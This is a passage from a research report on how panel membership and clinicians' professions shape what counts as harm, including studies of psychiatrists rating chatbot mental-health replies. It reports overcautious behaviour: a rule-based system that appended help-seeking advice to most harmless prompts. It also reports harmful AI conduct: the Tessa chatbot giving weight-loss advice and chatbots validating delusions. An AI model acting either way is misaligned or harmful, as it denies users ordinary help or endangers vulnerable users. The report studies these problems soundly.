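| Spinal manipulation for low back pain | Chiropractors | 33% / 9% | 45% / 54% |

Coulter (1995), in *Impact of varying panel membership on ratings of appropriateness in consensus panels*, reports that both spinal panels, including the specialist one, rejected manipulation more often than they approved it. The mixed panel also included chiropractors, so the comparison probably understates the gap between chiropractors and medical doctors.

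A small difference in the percentage of listed cases that two panels approve can mean a larger difference for patients, because some cases are far more common than others. For the neck operation, a table in the review by Murphy and colleagues gives much higher figures than the text does, with 70% rated appropriate by the surgeons and 38% by the mixed panel. These seem to be shares of patients who had the operation. If so, the surgeons' panel would have approved almost twice as many of those operations as the mixed panel, although it approved only ten percentage points more of the listed cases.

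Differences also appear inside mixed panels. Murphy and colleagues describe a 1996 study in which Kahan and colleagues divided panel members into doctors who perform a procedure, doctors who treat related diseases, and primary care doctors. Doctors who perform the procedure gave scores about one point higher on average than primary care doctors did. For coronary angiography, an X-ray examination of the heart's arteries, they rated 58% of cases appropriate, compared with 45% for doctors who treat related diseases and 23% for primary care doctors.

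A panel's single verdict hides splits like these. *Effect of Panel Composition on Physician Ratings of Appropriateness* (Herrin, Etchason and colleagues, 1997) re-examined a nine-member RAND panel that had rated how appropriate surgery was for a swollen aorta, the body's main artery. Across 782 cases, the three vascular surgeons gave an average score of 5.1 and the other six doctors gave 4.5. For the 221 cases the panel rated on whether surgery was necessary, the averages were 6.8 and 5.8. The split also explained a long-standing mismatch between the panel's ratings and the recommendations of the vascular surgeons' own societies. Developers' published results have the same weakness. OpenAI reports one combined figure for the psychiatrists and psychologists who scored its model, so readers can't see any similar gap between them.

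Money and pride are obvious possible reasons why specialists score their own work higher, but Murphy and colleagues mention two more charitable ones. Specialists may know the research on their procedure better, or they may know less about the alternatives. One exception in Kahan's data also counts against simple self-interest. Cardiologists perform coronary angioplasty, which widens a heart artery with a balloon, yet they rated it appropriate in 36% of cases, compared with 42% for the group that included surgeons.

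*A systematic review of factors affecting the judgments* (Hutchings and Raine, 2006) confirmed the basic pattern across a wider literature. It found 22 studies that compared members of the same group and 30 that compared whole groups. Specialty was the only characteristic with a consistent effect, while nationality showed no clear pattern. People whose own work would be measured against a set of criteria were also more critical of those criteria than others were. Chatbot users are in that position when a company writes a harm label, and they would probably object to some labels that seem reasonable to clinicians.

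Professions can disagree about which situations to rate as well as how to rate them. Murphy and colleagues describe a 1987 study in which two groups of stroke patients and one group of clinicians each listed the situations in which a stroke patient most needs to communicate. The two patient groups had 52% of their situations in common, but the clinicians' list matched the patients' lists on only 37%. No scoring method could have corrected this difference, because a panel can't rate situations that aren't on its list.

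Some variation between panels has nothing to do with profession. In a separate test, three similar panels rated hysterectomy and another three rated operations on the heart's arteries. Fitch and colleagues report that the hysterectomy panels agreed with one another less than the heart panels did, and that the research on the heart operations was much stronger. Who sits on a panel seems to matter more when the evidence is weak. If that holds outside surgery, panels should differ most over the newest harm labels, such as emotional reliance, which have the least research behind them.

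### An experiment on mental health treatments

Most of the comparisons above involve only two panels, so a few unusual individuals could have caused the difference. A team in England avoided this problem by setting up 16 groups (Carpenter, Hutchings and colleagues, 2007, *An experimental study of the influence of individual participant characteristics*). Eight groups consisted only of general practitioners (GPs), and eight mixed GPs with mental health professionals. The team also varied whether a group received a review of the research and whether it had to assume realistic or ideal health service budgets. Each combination of these three features had two groups.

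The 135 GPs and 42 mental health professionals judged 64 cases. Each case paired a patient who had chronic fatigue syndrome, irritable bowel syndrome or chronic back pain with one of four treatments: cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), behavioural therapy, a brief psychodynamic therapy or antidepressants. Members rated from 1 to 9 how far they agreed that the treatment was a good option for that patient. A mixed group had about eleven members, about five of them mental health professionals.

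Individual GPs and mental health professionals clearly differed at the first rating, before any discussion. GPs scored CBT about 1.2 points lower than mental health professionals did, behavioural therapy about 0.6 points lower, and the other two treatments about 0.3 points higher. Carpenter and colleagues had recruited the mental health professionals partly through an association of behavioural and cognitive psychotherapists, so their higher scores for CBT look like another case of people favouring what they practise.

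Discussion moved members' ratings towards the group's median. A member who started one point above it typically came down by about 0.3 points, and one who started below it rose by a similar amount. After allowing for this, mental health professionals still moved slightly further in favour of CBT than GPs did. The meeting probably narrowed the gap between the professions but didn't close it.

Yet a group's mix of professions had no significant effect on its median ratings overall. *An experimental study of determinants of the extent of disagreement* (Hutchings, Raine and colleagues, 2005) also found no significant difference between mixed groups and groups of GPs in how much their members disagreed.

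Individuals can differ when their groups do not, partly because averaging shrinks the difference. If five of eleven members score CBT 1.2 points higher, the group's average rises by only about half a point, which seldom moves a treatment into another category. In the invented example, by contrast, the two professions' averages were almost four points apart. The overall test also combined all four treatments, and the professions leaned in opposite directions on two of them, so some of their differences cancelled out. Carpenter and colleagues add that GPs gave similar ratings whether or not specialists were in their group, which suggests that the specialists did not persuade many of them.

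The experiment is therefore good evidence that changing a panel's membership does not always change its decisions. It is weaker evidence about corporate panels, because fewer than 7% of the people invited to the 16 groups took part, and the organisers invited ordinary practitioners at random. A company chooses well-known experts, who may have firmer opinions and disagree more with each other.

In the experiment, the groups' ratings agreed with the published evidence only about half the time. Groups of GPs alone agreed with it more often than groups that also included specialists, and groups that received a review of the research agreed with it more often than those that didn't. A company that wants its harm labels to follow the evidence may gain as much from giving its advisers a good summary of the research as from inviting another profession.

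However, Raine, Sanderson and Black point out in *Developing clinical guidelines* that a guideline tells doctors what they ought to do, and research can't establish that without a judgement about which goals matter. They propose that panels publish how closely members agreed on each recommendation and why they differed, for example because they read the same study differently or had different experience with patients. Readers would then be able to see when a recommendation depended on who was invited to join the panel.

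### Who speaks and who gives way

The English groups re-scored their cases in private, so a junior member's score counted as much as a professor's. Most committees instead reach their conclusions by talking. Pagliari (2002), in *Impact of group structure and process on multidisciplinary evidence-based guideline development*, recorded four three-hour meetings of a group writing a guideline for general practice. The group had 19 core members, including hospital consultants, GPs, a nurse, a dietitian, a pharmacist, an economist and a patient advocate. The study measured each person's share of the words spoken at the meetings they attended.

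The chairman, himself a GP, spoke most, followed by the six hospital consultants and two other senior experts. The three remaining GPs said much less, although the guideline was for GPs, and the nurse and the pharmacist said least of all. The meetings were friendly, with little open conflict, so nobody appears to have shouted the quieter members down. Pagliari suggests that having so many senior members made the imbalance worse, because the lowest-status members were also the least likely to have a colleague from their own profession on the panel.

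Only four core members came to all four meetings, and the patient representative and the economist came to one each. The group that usually met was therefore far less varied than an announcement listing all 19 names would have suggested.

The study observed only one group and did not check whether the guideline reflected the views of the members who talked most. Murphy and colleagues cite research in which people who spoke a lot seemed influential to others, but expertise better predicted who actually changed the outcome. A nurse who says little but is right could therefore have more influence than her speaking time suggests.

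Kahan's panels show influence more directly, because each member scored the cases before and after the discussion. Primary care doctors moved towards the group's original median more than the specialists did. On angioplasty, they scored 0.76 for this kind of movement, compared with 0.33 for the doctors who perform the procedure. The primary care doctors may have deferred to people of higher status, learned from colleagues who knew the procedure better, or started further from the median and so had more room to move. Whatever the reason, a mixed panel can end up closer to the specialists' view than its membership would suggest.

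Pagliari recommends that members judge each recommendation privately before publication, and that organisers give every member some support from peers. OpenAI's council, which now has one physician and five people from research and technology, would be a good place to try both. The company's rater pool already has some of this protection if its members score responses separately.

### The dispute over gaming disorder

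These medical panels all rated treatments for patients whose condition had already been identified. An AI developer's advisers must first decide whether a user's behaviour is a problem at all. They also seldom have a procedure of their own to favour, except perhaps referral to a therapist. Profession may explain less of the variation in their judgements than it does among surgeons, since even psychiatrists often disagree with one another when rating chatbots' responses. The surgical figures therefore can't be used to predict how much a psychiatrist and a social worker would differ over a teenager's chatbot habit. Deciding whether to recognise a new disorder is a closer parallel to the advisers' task.

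In May 2019 the member states of the World Health Organization (WHO) adopted a new edition of its International Classification of Diseases, which includes gaming disorder. A person with the disorder has lost control over gaming, puts it ahead of other interests and daily activities, and continues despite harmful consequences. The pattern must seriously impair the person's life and normally last at least a year. OpenAI's definition of emotional reliance is similar in that both definitions depend on what an activity displaces, not just on how many hours it takes.

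The WHO had held regular meetings of outside experts on the subject since 2014, and it described the outcome as a consensus across disciplines and regions. The proposal's prominent defenders included psychiatrists, addiction specialists, clinical psychologists and public health researchers, while many of its best-known critics studied games, media and communication.

In 2017 the games researcher Espen Aarseth and 25 colleagues asked the WHO to drop its proposed diagnosis of gaming disorder. They accepted that some people have serious problems with gaming, but thought the research was of low quality and had borrowed too heavily from criteria for drug use and gambling. They pointed out that researchers still did not agree on the symptoms. They argued that a formal diagnosis would feed a moral panic, stigmatise millions of children who play normally and lead doctors to treat many who were not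 ill. They added that some heavy players might be depressed or anxious and need help with that rather than with gaming.

The addiction researcher Hans-Jürgen Rumpf and colleagues replied in 2018 that the critics had overlooked clinical and public health needs. People were already suffering, they argued, and a recognised diagnosis would make it easier to treat them and prevent further cases. They also raised the question of bias, writing that the games industry would benefit from a finding that gaming disorder was not a public health problem, and that arguments from media psychology, games research and communication science might help it. This point was weak, because an argument can be useful to an industry and still be correct, but it shows that both sides saw the dispute partly as one between disciplines.

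Aarseth's group worried most about false alarms and Rumpf's about misses, the same two errors that arise when a company sets a threshold. Their jobs may help explain the difference. A clinician who treats addiction mostly meets players with severe problems, while a researcher who surveys players mostly meets people who are fine. Both can generalise from real experience and reach different estimates of how common the problem is and how much harm a label would do.

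Profession does not explain the whole dispute. The critics included a psychiatrist, Vladan Starcevic, and Andrew Przybylski, who later joined and left OpenAI's council. Psychologists signed papers on both sides. The American Psychiatric Association had relied heavily on psychiatrists, as the WHO did, but was more cautious about the same behaviour. In 2013 it listed "internet gaming disorder" only as a condition that needed further study.

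## What do psychiatrists and psychologists count as harm, and do they agree?

Psychiatrists and psychologists scored all the responses in the clinician ratings that OpenAI published in October 2025, so their idea of harm matters a great deal. Both professions learn to look for symptoms, judge their severity and refer people to suitable care, and this training affects which user behaviour they notice. Even clinicians with the same training can disagree about a particular response. Three psychiatrists who rated the same 360 chatbot responses often gave them very different scores.

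### Symptoms, severity and referral

*AI and Suicide Prevention*, a primer by Saltz and Leibowicz (2026), describes how clinicians judge suicide risk. They wrote it for a March 2026 workshop at OpenAI's New York offices, where the nonprofit Partnership on AI brought together more than 50 people from AI companies, mental health organisations and other groups.

Clinicians assess suicide risk partly from what a person says, which may be an open statement of suicidal thoughts or a remark about being a burden to everyone. They also consider circumstances such as recent legal trouble, isolation and access to a gun. Past behaviour, especially earlier suicide attempts and self-harm, is the strongest predictor, but a chatbot usually knows nothing about a user's history.

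Clinicians judge severity with structured tools, most notably the Columbia Suicide Severity Rating Scale, that rank risk in levels. In the primer's version, the lowest level is self-harm to relieve emotional pain, without any wish to die. The higher levels are, in order, passive thoughts (wishing to be dead), active thoughts of suicide, planning, intent, preparation and an attempt. People can move up and down these levels within a single conversation.

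The last step is referral, and clinicians care how it happens. In a "warm handoff", one professional introduces the patient directly to the next instead of passing on a phone number. Saltz and Leibowicz point out that a chatbot that shows a crisis number and ends the conversation may not meet clinical standards for adequate support. Clinicians may therefore see a refusal that engineers consider cautious as abandonment.

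Clinical training covers much more than suicide. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues, 2026) tested nine chatbots on simulated users whose profiles three psychiatrists helped write. A user prone to psychosis sees hidden meaning or threats in ordinary events. One prone to mania is unusually confident, sleeps little and feels everything is urgent. The other profiles describe depression, obsessive-compulsive disorder and an intense fear of abandonment.

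These profiles reveal harms that an untrained reader could easily miss because the chatbot may sound kind. Reassurance helps most worried people, but it can reinforce compulsions in someone with obsessive-compulsive disorder. Agreeing with a frightened user may strengthen a delusion. Clinicians can object to a response with no dangerous information that the user would probably rate highly.

### What the clinical frame leaves out

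In *From Clinical Judgment to Checkable Rules*, Lyu, Wislocki and colleagues (2026) had two doctoral trainees in clinical psychology turn their judgement into four checks on a chatbot's replies. A reply must include a crisis resource if the user is in crisis or the conversation is about self-harm. It must refer the user to a licensed professional if their condition is at least moderately severe. It must never give a dose for a medication it names, and it must not encourage self-harm or disordered eating.

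Severity depends partly on functional impairment, which is how much a problem interferes with someone's daily life. But the trainees counted impairment only when it was linked to a person's symptoms or state of mind. Suppose one user has stopped going to work because she can't face getting out of bed, and another because she can't afford to repair her car. The trainees would count only the first user's impairment, even if both users are about to lose their jobs.

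That is a sensible rule for deciding who needs a psychologist, but it becomes a problem if a company has no other rule that would cover the second user. The four checks do not cover money, housing or privacy, and neither do the 13 mental health dimensions on which Weilnhammer and colleagues scored their chatbots.

Clinicians consider people's circumstances, but often as causes of another harm. Saltz and Leibowicz list isolation, trauma and legal problems among the risk factors for suicide. An unsafe home then matters because it makes suicide more likely, and a user who is in danger at home but not suicidal has no place on the ladder. They discuss privacy mainly as a trade-off, since preventing a suicide may require sharing what a user has disclosed. They ask whether a chatbot should break confidentiality in an emergency, as clinicians sometimes must, and note that users' disclosures lack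 the legal protection of medical records.

The clinical habit of referring people for help can also lead an AI system to recommend it too often. The system Lyu and colleagues built defaulted to the worst case whenever it could not determine how distressed a user was. They tested it on 500 borderline health prompts, each judged harmless by most of a group of safety models. It left only 56 replies unchanged and added a line recommending professional help to 364. Much of this happened because the language model that read the conversations often failed to settle on a level of distress. The trainees still chose to keep the cautious setting after the researchers showed them its drawbacks and offered alternatives.

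### Should anyone have a risk level?

Mental health professionals disagree about whether to assign risk levels. Saltz and Leibowicz explain that someone labelled "low-risk" may soon act on thoughts they never mentioned, and that someone labelled "high-risk" may suffer needlessly in the mental health system after they have calmed down. They quote Robert Litman, a founder of the first suicide prevention centre, who estimated that only three or four of every hundred people at high risk would die by suicide over the next couple of years.

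NHS England's *Staying safe from suicide* (April 2025) rejects static labels such as low, medium and high risk as "unacceptable", because suicidal impulses can change within minutes. Of the seventeen people who die by suicide in the UK every day, five are in contact with mental health services, and staff had assessed four of those five as at low or no risk at their last contact. In *New NHSE suicide guidance will "greatly benefit vulnerable people" says RCPsych* (2025), the Royal College of Psychiatrists supported the change, and its patient safety lead welcomed the move away from "tick-box risk assessments".

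The four-in-five figure shows that a service that helped only patients rated high-risk would miss most of the people who die. The ratings could still be better than guesses, because most deaths will occur in the low-risk group if staff put nearly all their patients in it.

A chatbot company can't avoid the problem by dropping the labels, because its classifier still has to put every conversation above or below a threshold. The company can reassess the user after each message, which partly answers the objection that labels are static, but its predictions will still have poor accuracy. NHS England wants clinicians to replace the labels with an individual assessment of each patient's safety and needs, which a company cannot do by hand for hundreds of millions of users. That strengthens the case for setting a low threshold for mild help, such as a helpline number.

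### Three psychiatrists and 360 responses

The most detailed evidence on whether clinicians agree about chatbots comes from Jafari, Rust and colleagues' *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026). They wrote 90 prompts from imaginary users, varying how severe the symptoms were and how directly the user described them. GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2 each answered all 90, producing 360 responses.

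The prompts covered ten risks, such as supporting suicidal thoughts, going along with delusions and encouraging avoidance in someone with anxiety. All ten concern symptoms or diagnosable conditions, so the study could show whether psychiatrists disagree about clinical harms but not whether they would count anything non-clinical as harm.

Three certified psychiatrists, all trained in the United States, scored every response from 1 to 5 on eight factors: severity of potential harm, likelihood of harm, correctness, relevance, active listening, empathy, boundaries (how clearly the chatbot states its limits) and actionability (how practical its suggestions are). Before scoring, they spent 90 minutes discussing the scales and practising together. They did not know which model had written each response.

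Jafari and colleagues measured agreement mainly with the intraclass correlation coefficient, or ICC. It gives the share of all the variation in scores that comes from real differences between the responses:

**ICC = variation between responses / (variation between responses + variation between raters + leftover variation)**

An ICC of 1 means the raters gave identical scores, and a value near 0 means you can learn almost nothing about a response from its score. The version used here is also lower when one rater is consistently stricter than another. If one psychiatrist gives three responses 5, 4 and 3 and another gives them 4, 3 and 2, both rank the responses in the same order, but the ICC is only 0.67.

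By a common convention, anything below 0.40 is poor. All eight factors fell below that:

| Factor | ICC for one rater | ICC for the average of three |
|---|---|---|
| Boundaries | 0.087 | 0.223 |
| Likelihood of harm | 0.161 | 0.366 |
| Severity of harm | 0.186 | 0.406 |
| Correctness | 0.204 | 0.434 |
| Empathy | 0.204 | 0.435 |
| Relevance | 0.256 | 0.507 |
| Actionability | 0.274 | 0.532 |
| Active listening | 0.295 | 0.556 |

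The three psychiatrists disagreed most about responses that might reinforce hallucinations or support suicidal thoughts, where a typical score was about 0.60 points from their average on a five-point scale. They disagreed least about responses to users with attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), where the gap was 0.46 points. Jafari and colleagues emphasise that disagreement was greatest where the stakes were highest. The pattern is statistically significant, but the difference is only about 0.14 points, so the psychiatrists were not close to agreement on the easier subjects either.

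Interviews afterwards revealed three outlooks. Expert A put safety first and asked of each response, "could this hurt someone?" A generally accepted responses that avoided active harm, even if they missed a chance to help, and gave the highest average score (4.19). Expert B cared most about whether the user would stay engaged and seek help. B considered a safe but cold answer a failure because the person might close the chat and never try again, and gave an average of 3.76. Expert C emphasised cultural context and the fact that a chatbot can't know who is reading, and gave an average of 3.64.

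The experts disagreed most about boundaries. Expert C gave a high score only if the chatbot explicitly reminded the user that it was an AI and not a professional. Few responses did, and C gave 332 of the 360 a 2. Expert A was satisfied if the response didn't claim to be therapy and suggested professional help. C gave a 2 to 163 of the 170 responses that A gave a 4. The suicide-prevention coalition that wrote to chatbot companies in 2025 asked for a reminder similar to the one C required.

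### When an average matches nobody

The usual way to resolve disagreement is to average the scores. For most of those 170 responses, the average of A's 4 and C's 2 is 3, a score that neither of them would have given. No response lies halfway between their standards either, since a chatbot either reminds the user that it is an AI or doesn't. A company that trains its model on the average would follow a policy that nobody on its panel proposed.

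More raters would make the average steadier. If a single rater's ICC is r, the average of k similar raters has a reliability of:

**k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)**

With all eight factors combined, the three psychiatrists had a single-rater ICC of 0.269, and their average had an ICC of 0.525. To reach 0.75, the usual mark for excellent reliability, a company would need about 9 such psychiatrists for the factors combined and 32 for boundaries alone. OpenAI's pool of more than 170 clinicians could easily supply them. But a reliable average shows only the middle of the pool's opinions, and it would be just as reliable if half the pool agreed with A and half with C.

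Some of the study's low agreement scores may exaggerate the disagreement. Statistics like the ICC fall when the things being rated hardly differ, however closely the raters agree. In *Evaluating Scaffolding-Oriented Multi-Agent Large Language Model System for Clinical Interview Training* (2026), three experts judged whether simulated patients had kept to their scripts. Nearly all had, so the agreement statistic was close to zero. The four chatbots may also have given fairly similar answers. Experts A and C gave exactly the same score in a third of their comparisons, which suggests less disagreement than their ICC of 0.269 does. But similar answers don't explain the gap on boundaries, where their averages were 1.7 points apart.

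Jafari and colleagues also describe their two harm scales inconsistently, first calling 5 the best score on every factor but later treating a high harm score as a sign of danger. Expert C gave the highest harm scores of the three raters, which could mean that C found the responses either more dangerous or safer than the others did. Jafari and colleagues assume C found them more dangerous and conclude that C was consistently strict. The ambiguity doesn't affect the findings on boundaries and empathy.

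Jafari and colleagues doubt that more training would have helped, because the experts were applying different philosophies rather than misunderstanding the task. That seems too strong for boundaries, where the rubric could have specified whether a response needs an explicit reminder that the chatbot is an AI. C would then probably have scored many responses differently, and the scores would have agreed more, though A and C would still have disagreed about whether the rule was good.

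Psychiatrists also disagree about diagnoses. Jafari and colleagues cite trials of the main American diagnostic manual in which agreement ranged from 0.20 to 0.78 depending on the diagnosis, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Specialists in other fields disagree about chatbots too. In *Blinded Multi-Rater Comparative Evaluation of a Large Language Model and Clinician-Authored Responses* (2026), senior diabetes clinicians scored answers by a chatbot and by other clinicians. The ICC for the average of three raters ranged from 0.223 to 0.590, almost the same range as the psychiatrists'. It was lowest for clinical accuracy, where one might expect doctors to agree most.

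### Studies in which raters agreed more

OpenAI's clinicians seem to have done much better. OpenAI reported that they reached the same conclusion about whether a response was desirable 71 to 77% of the time, and it called this reliability "fair". But two raters who choose between only two answers will often agree by luck. Cohen's kappa, a common statistic, corrects for this:

**kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)**

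The kappa for OpenAI's clinicians depends on how many responses they considered undesirable, which OpenAI did not report. If they considered half undesirable, chance alone would produce 50% agreement, and OpenAI's figures would correspond to a kappa of 0.42 to 0.54. If they considered a fifth undesirable, chance agreement would be 68% and kappa only 0.09 to 0.28. OpenAI's clinicians may therefore have agreed either moderately well or hardly better than Jafari's psychiatrists did.

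The best result from practising clinicians comes from VERA-MH, a test the mental health company Spring Health developed to measure how chatbots respond to suicidal users. Bentley, Belli and colleagues (2026), in *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, asked six of the company's clinicians, two psychologists and four counsellors or family therapists, to rate 90 simulated conversations. Three of the six rated each conversation on whether the chatbot detected the risk, asked about it, guided the user to human care, held a supportive conversation and respected its limits as an AI. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.77. Like kappa, alpha is 0 at chance level and 1 when agreement is perfect.

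Even these clinicians disagreed about a quarter of the time. In the most common disagreement, one clinician rated a response as best practice while another thought it had a high potential for harm.

In *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations*, Reese, Haimes and colleagues (2026) worked with psychologists and psychiatrists to write seven yes-or-no questions for judging AI responses to users with psychosis. The questions include whether a response validates the user's delusion and whether it fails to suggest professional help. Two people without clinical training applied the questions, and their answers agreed closely (kappa = 0.80). This is evidence that the questions were clear, but not that clinicians agree on what counts as harm.

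| Study | Raters | Choices | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jafari and colleagues | 3 psychiatrists | 1 to 5 on eight factors | ICC 0.087 to 0.295 |
| Weilnhammer and colleagues | 27 doctors, none listed as a psychiatrist | Slider from 1 to 10 | ICC 0.31 |
| OpenAI | Psychiatrists and psychologists | Desirable or undesirable | 71 to 77%, not corrected for chance |
| Lyu and colleagues | 2 psychology trainees | Whether each of four checks applies | Kappa 0.50 to 0.88 |
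| Bentley and colleagues | 2 psychologists, 4 counsellors or therapists | Four categories on five dimensions | Alpha 0.77 |
| Reese and colleagues | 2 people without clinical training | Seven yes-or-no questions | Kappa 0.80 |

### Why the results differ so much

The studies differ in several ways, so nobody can say exactly how much each difference matters. The number of rating options probably explains part of the gap in agreement. Raters who all dislike a response can still disagree about how bad it is on a ten-point slider, but that disagreement disappears if they only answer yes or no.

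How specific the questions are seems to matter more. The doctors in the study by Weilnhammer and colleagues rated how safe a response was "from a mental health perspective", with a page of guidance and examples. Spring Health's clinicians filled in a form with 30 specific items, and their answers determined the rating. A single serious fault, such as failing to provide a crisis resource when the user needed one, was enough for the worst category.

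In the study by Lyu and colleagues, the same two trainees applied all four checks, so their agreement can be compared across them. They agreed closely on the ban on giving doses (0.88), though only a handful of cases triggered it. Their agreement was only 0.50 on whether a user needed a referral, which depends on judging severity. They also had trouble with the check on crisis resources, partly because nobody had settled whether self-harm without suicidal intent should count. One trainee decided in writing that it should, and in the final version of the system that decision changed the verdict on 42 of 294 conversations.

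Training differed too. Jafari's psychiatrists had one session and then worked alone. Jafari and colleagues kept training short because they worried that, with longer discussion, the study would measure conformity instead of independent judgement. Spring Health's clinicians trained together, received feedback after every 30 conversations and worked for the company that had written the rubric, so some of their agreement may reflect a shared workplace.

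The choice of statistic makes the gap look larger than it is. Raw percentages make agreement look higher, while the ICC falls when one rater is stricter than the others or when the responses are similar. Spring Health's conversations were also well spread across the categories, which makes a high alpha easier to reach. Roughly a third of the ratings fell in each of the top two categories and a quarter in the worst.

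A specific rubric can produce agreement by settling the disputed question in advance. VERA-MH puts a chatbot's failure to remind users that it is an AI in its middle category, less than ideal but unlikely to cause harm. Experts A and C could both have applied that rule consistently, but the rule would have decided their dispute for them and hidden it.

Rubric writers can decide such questions differently even after consulting the same professions. OpenAI published a sample answer to a user who believes that aircraft are stealing his thoughts, to illustrate behaviour it had trained with clinicians' help. The chatbot tells him that no aircraft can do this, suggests ways to calm down and invites him to keep talking. All three would count against it under the criteria that Reese and colleagues developed with psychologists and psychiatrists. Under these criteria, challenging a delusion is unsafe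 because the user may look for proof, and the chatbot should refer the user to professional help without giving other advice or continuing the conversation. OpenAI's answer does recommend professional help, as the criteria require.

### How much a profession reveals about its members

If psychiatrists differ this much, knowing which professions are on a panel gives only a rough idea of what the panel will call harmful. Three psychiatrists could have three different outlooks, and a company that consulted five professions could still get a single outlook if everyone it chose put safety first, as Expert A did.

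The Spring Health data allow a small test of whether profession explains disagreement. One psychologist and two counsellors or therapists rated each conversation. On 113 occasions, two of the three gave the same rating and the other gave a different one. If the professions had seen the conversations differently, the psychologist would often have given the different rating. Chance alone would have produced this result about 38 times, but it happened 7 times. In the other 106 splits, the two counsellors or therapists disagreed with each other. The clinicians shared an employer, a rubric and training, which may have removed differences that would appear elsewhere.

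The study shows that experienced members of one profession can differ greatly after the same preparation, but three psychiatrists are too few to show what psychiatrists in general think. Nobody knows how common Expert C's standard is, or whether an expert's outlook is typical of a subspecialty or a country, or is theirs alone. None of the three rated the same response twice, so the study also can't distinguish a firm philosophy from an ordinary change of mind.

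Profession may still have more effect on which harms are listed than on how responses are scored. The three psychiatrists disagreed about how a chatbot should respond to hallucinations, but they had no reason in the study to ask whether the user had somewhere safe to sleep. Jafari and colleagues expect that including patients, carers and peer support workers would add to the disagreement, though they did not test this.

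They recommend that companies publish how well raters agree on each factor, and ask experts to describe their outlook before rating anything. OpenAI could also use its existing ratings to compare how much psychiatrists differ among themselves with how much they differ from psychologists.

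## Why do eating-disorder specialists see harm in ordinary diet advice?

Most people who ask a chatbot for help losing weight can safely follow a sensible answer, but the same answer can worsen an eating disorder. General psychiatrists and psychologists mostly look for danger in replies to users who have described symptoms. Eating-disorder specialists also worry about users who seem well, and about advice that is accurate.

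In *From Symptoms to Systems*, Winecoff and Klyman (2025) asked 15 experts about these risks. People with eating disorders often think in black and white, so they may turn a general guideline into a strict personal rule. The right advice also depends on who is asking. Brittany Matheson of Stanford University said that a doughnut may be a poor breakfast for someone with diabetes but the healthiest choice for someone with anorexia. The psychologist Ellen Fitzsimmons-Craft said that a chatbot's answer may match official guidelines and still be "just wrong for this population."

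Many people at risk do not present themselves as ill. *Safer for Whom?* (Wang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) explains that these people may see their behaviour as progress towards a personal goal. Others know they are ill and hide it. A chatbot often has only the question, but a clinician can also pick up clues from a patient's tone, history and body language, and may respond to the worry behind a question about food instead of answering it.

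General safety guides have tended to miss this kind of harm. MLCommons, an industry consortium, included eating disorders in its first AI safety benchmark, but counted only content that enables, encourages or endorses intentional self-harm. Although dieting advice and negative body image are known risk factors, the benchmark explicitly excluded them, so a chatbot could have passed it while writing diet plans for a teenager with anorexia.

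### Tessa, a chatbot that specialists designed

In May 2023 the National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), a US charity, withdrew its chatbot Tessa because it had given users weight-loss advice. Fitzsimmons-Craft had helped lead the team that built Tessa with NEDA's funding. Psychologists and psychiatrists who specialise in eating disorders had developed its replies, according to the television station KSHB.

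*The Challenges in Designing a Prevention Chatbot for Eating Disorders* (Chan, Fitzsimmons-Craft and colleagues, 2022) describes the original version of Tessa, a chatbot that led women aged 18 to 30 through eight conversations on subjects such as body image and media literacy. The women were at risk of an eating disorder but did not have one. Tessa chose from prewritten replies, so the designers could check all of them in advance.

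The team reviewed up to 52,129 comments from 2,409 users and found that even these replies sometimes encouraged harmful thinking, because Tessa praised users automatically. Asked to describe when they had felt best about their body, one user mentioned a time when they were underweight. Tessa congratulated the user and promised to help them feel that good more often. The designers replaced most of the praise with neutral wording, and from March 2020 they found only a few minor errors.

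Cass, the company that operated Tessa, upgraded the system in 2022. According to Michigan Public's *An eating disorders chatbot offered dieting advice, raising fears about AI* (2023), the upgrade included a question-and-answer feature that used generative AI. With this feature, Tessa could produce replies that no specialist had read.

In October 2022 Monika Ostroff, who runs another eating-disorder charity, complained that Tessa had divided snacks into healthy and unhealthy ones and urged her to choose the healthy ones. Ostroff thought this advice, which many parents give their children, encouraged a "diet culture" mentality. In May 2023 Sharon Maxwell, an eating-disorder consultant who had struggled with an eating disorder herself since childhood, tried Tessa after hearing that NEDA was closing its helpline and promoting the chatbot. Tessa gave her weight-loss targets that reminded her of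 a commercial diet programme she had joined at the age of ten. She said the advice might sound harmless to most people. Less than a day after she sent NEDA screenshots, it announced that it had taken Tessa down.

The parties disagreed about who was responsible. NEDA's chief executive said Cass had never told the charity about the change, while Cass's founder said it was part of NEDA's contract. The founder also blamed the advice about snacks on prewritten text, but Fitzsimmons-Craft denied that her team had written it. If both are right, someone else added to the specialists' scripts.

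Sharp, Torous and West (2023), in *Ethical Challenges in AI Approaches to Eating Disorders*, question whether even the original Tessa was truly rule-based, because it used an AI algorithm to detect the tone of users' comments. They cite a reply that praised the "great qualities" of a user who had just expressed self-hatred. But that reply was a standard script, and Chan and colleagues list tone detection among their remedies for it. The example better shows that experts can't foresee every answer users will give to their questions. The original designers handled this by reading transcripts, which took at most 60 hours over six months. Similar checks after the upgrade would probably have found the diet advice before Maxwell did.

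### Rules on social media

NEDA has also influenced what two much larger companies, TikTok and YouTube, treat as harmful. In 2020 Tara Wadhwa, a safety policy manager at TikTok, announced that the app would redirect searches for terms supplied by NEDA to the charity's helpline. YouTube's *An updated approach to eating disorder-related content*, from April 2023, credits NEDA and other groups with helping the company understand "imitable behavior", which viewers at risk might copy.

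Specialist advice also widened the range of content that TikTok treated as harmful. After consulting eating-disorder experts, researchers and physicians, TikTok said it would remove videos that promote disordered eating, including short-term fasting and excessive exercise, Dazed reported. People can do either without having a diagnosable eating disorder, or for reasons unrelated to weight, so a wider category needs exceptions. ArcaMax's *TikTok to crack down on content that promotes disordered eating* describes later rules that still allowed religious fasting, marathon training and bodybuilding competitions. One creator thought TikTok was "overcompensating".

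Recovery posts are the hardest to judge because people who explain how they got better often describe what they used to do. YouTube may age-restrict such videos. Its head of health, Garth Graham, told Good Morning America that details of past behaviour could trigger some viewers. The restriction may protect young viewers at risk, but it also keeps recovery stories from those who are trying to recover. TikTok's later rules let users condemn disordered eating only if they did not show or describe a diet or behaviour, which left little room for personal stories.

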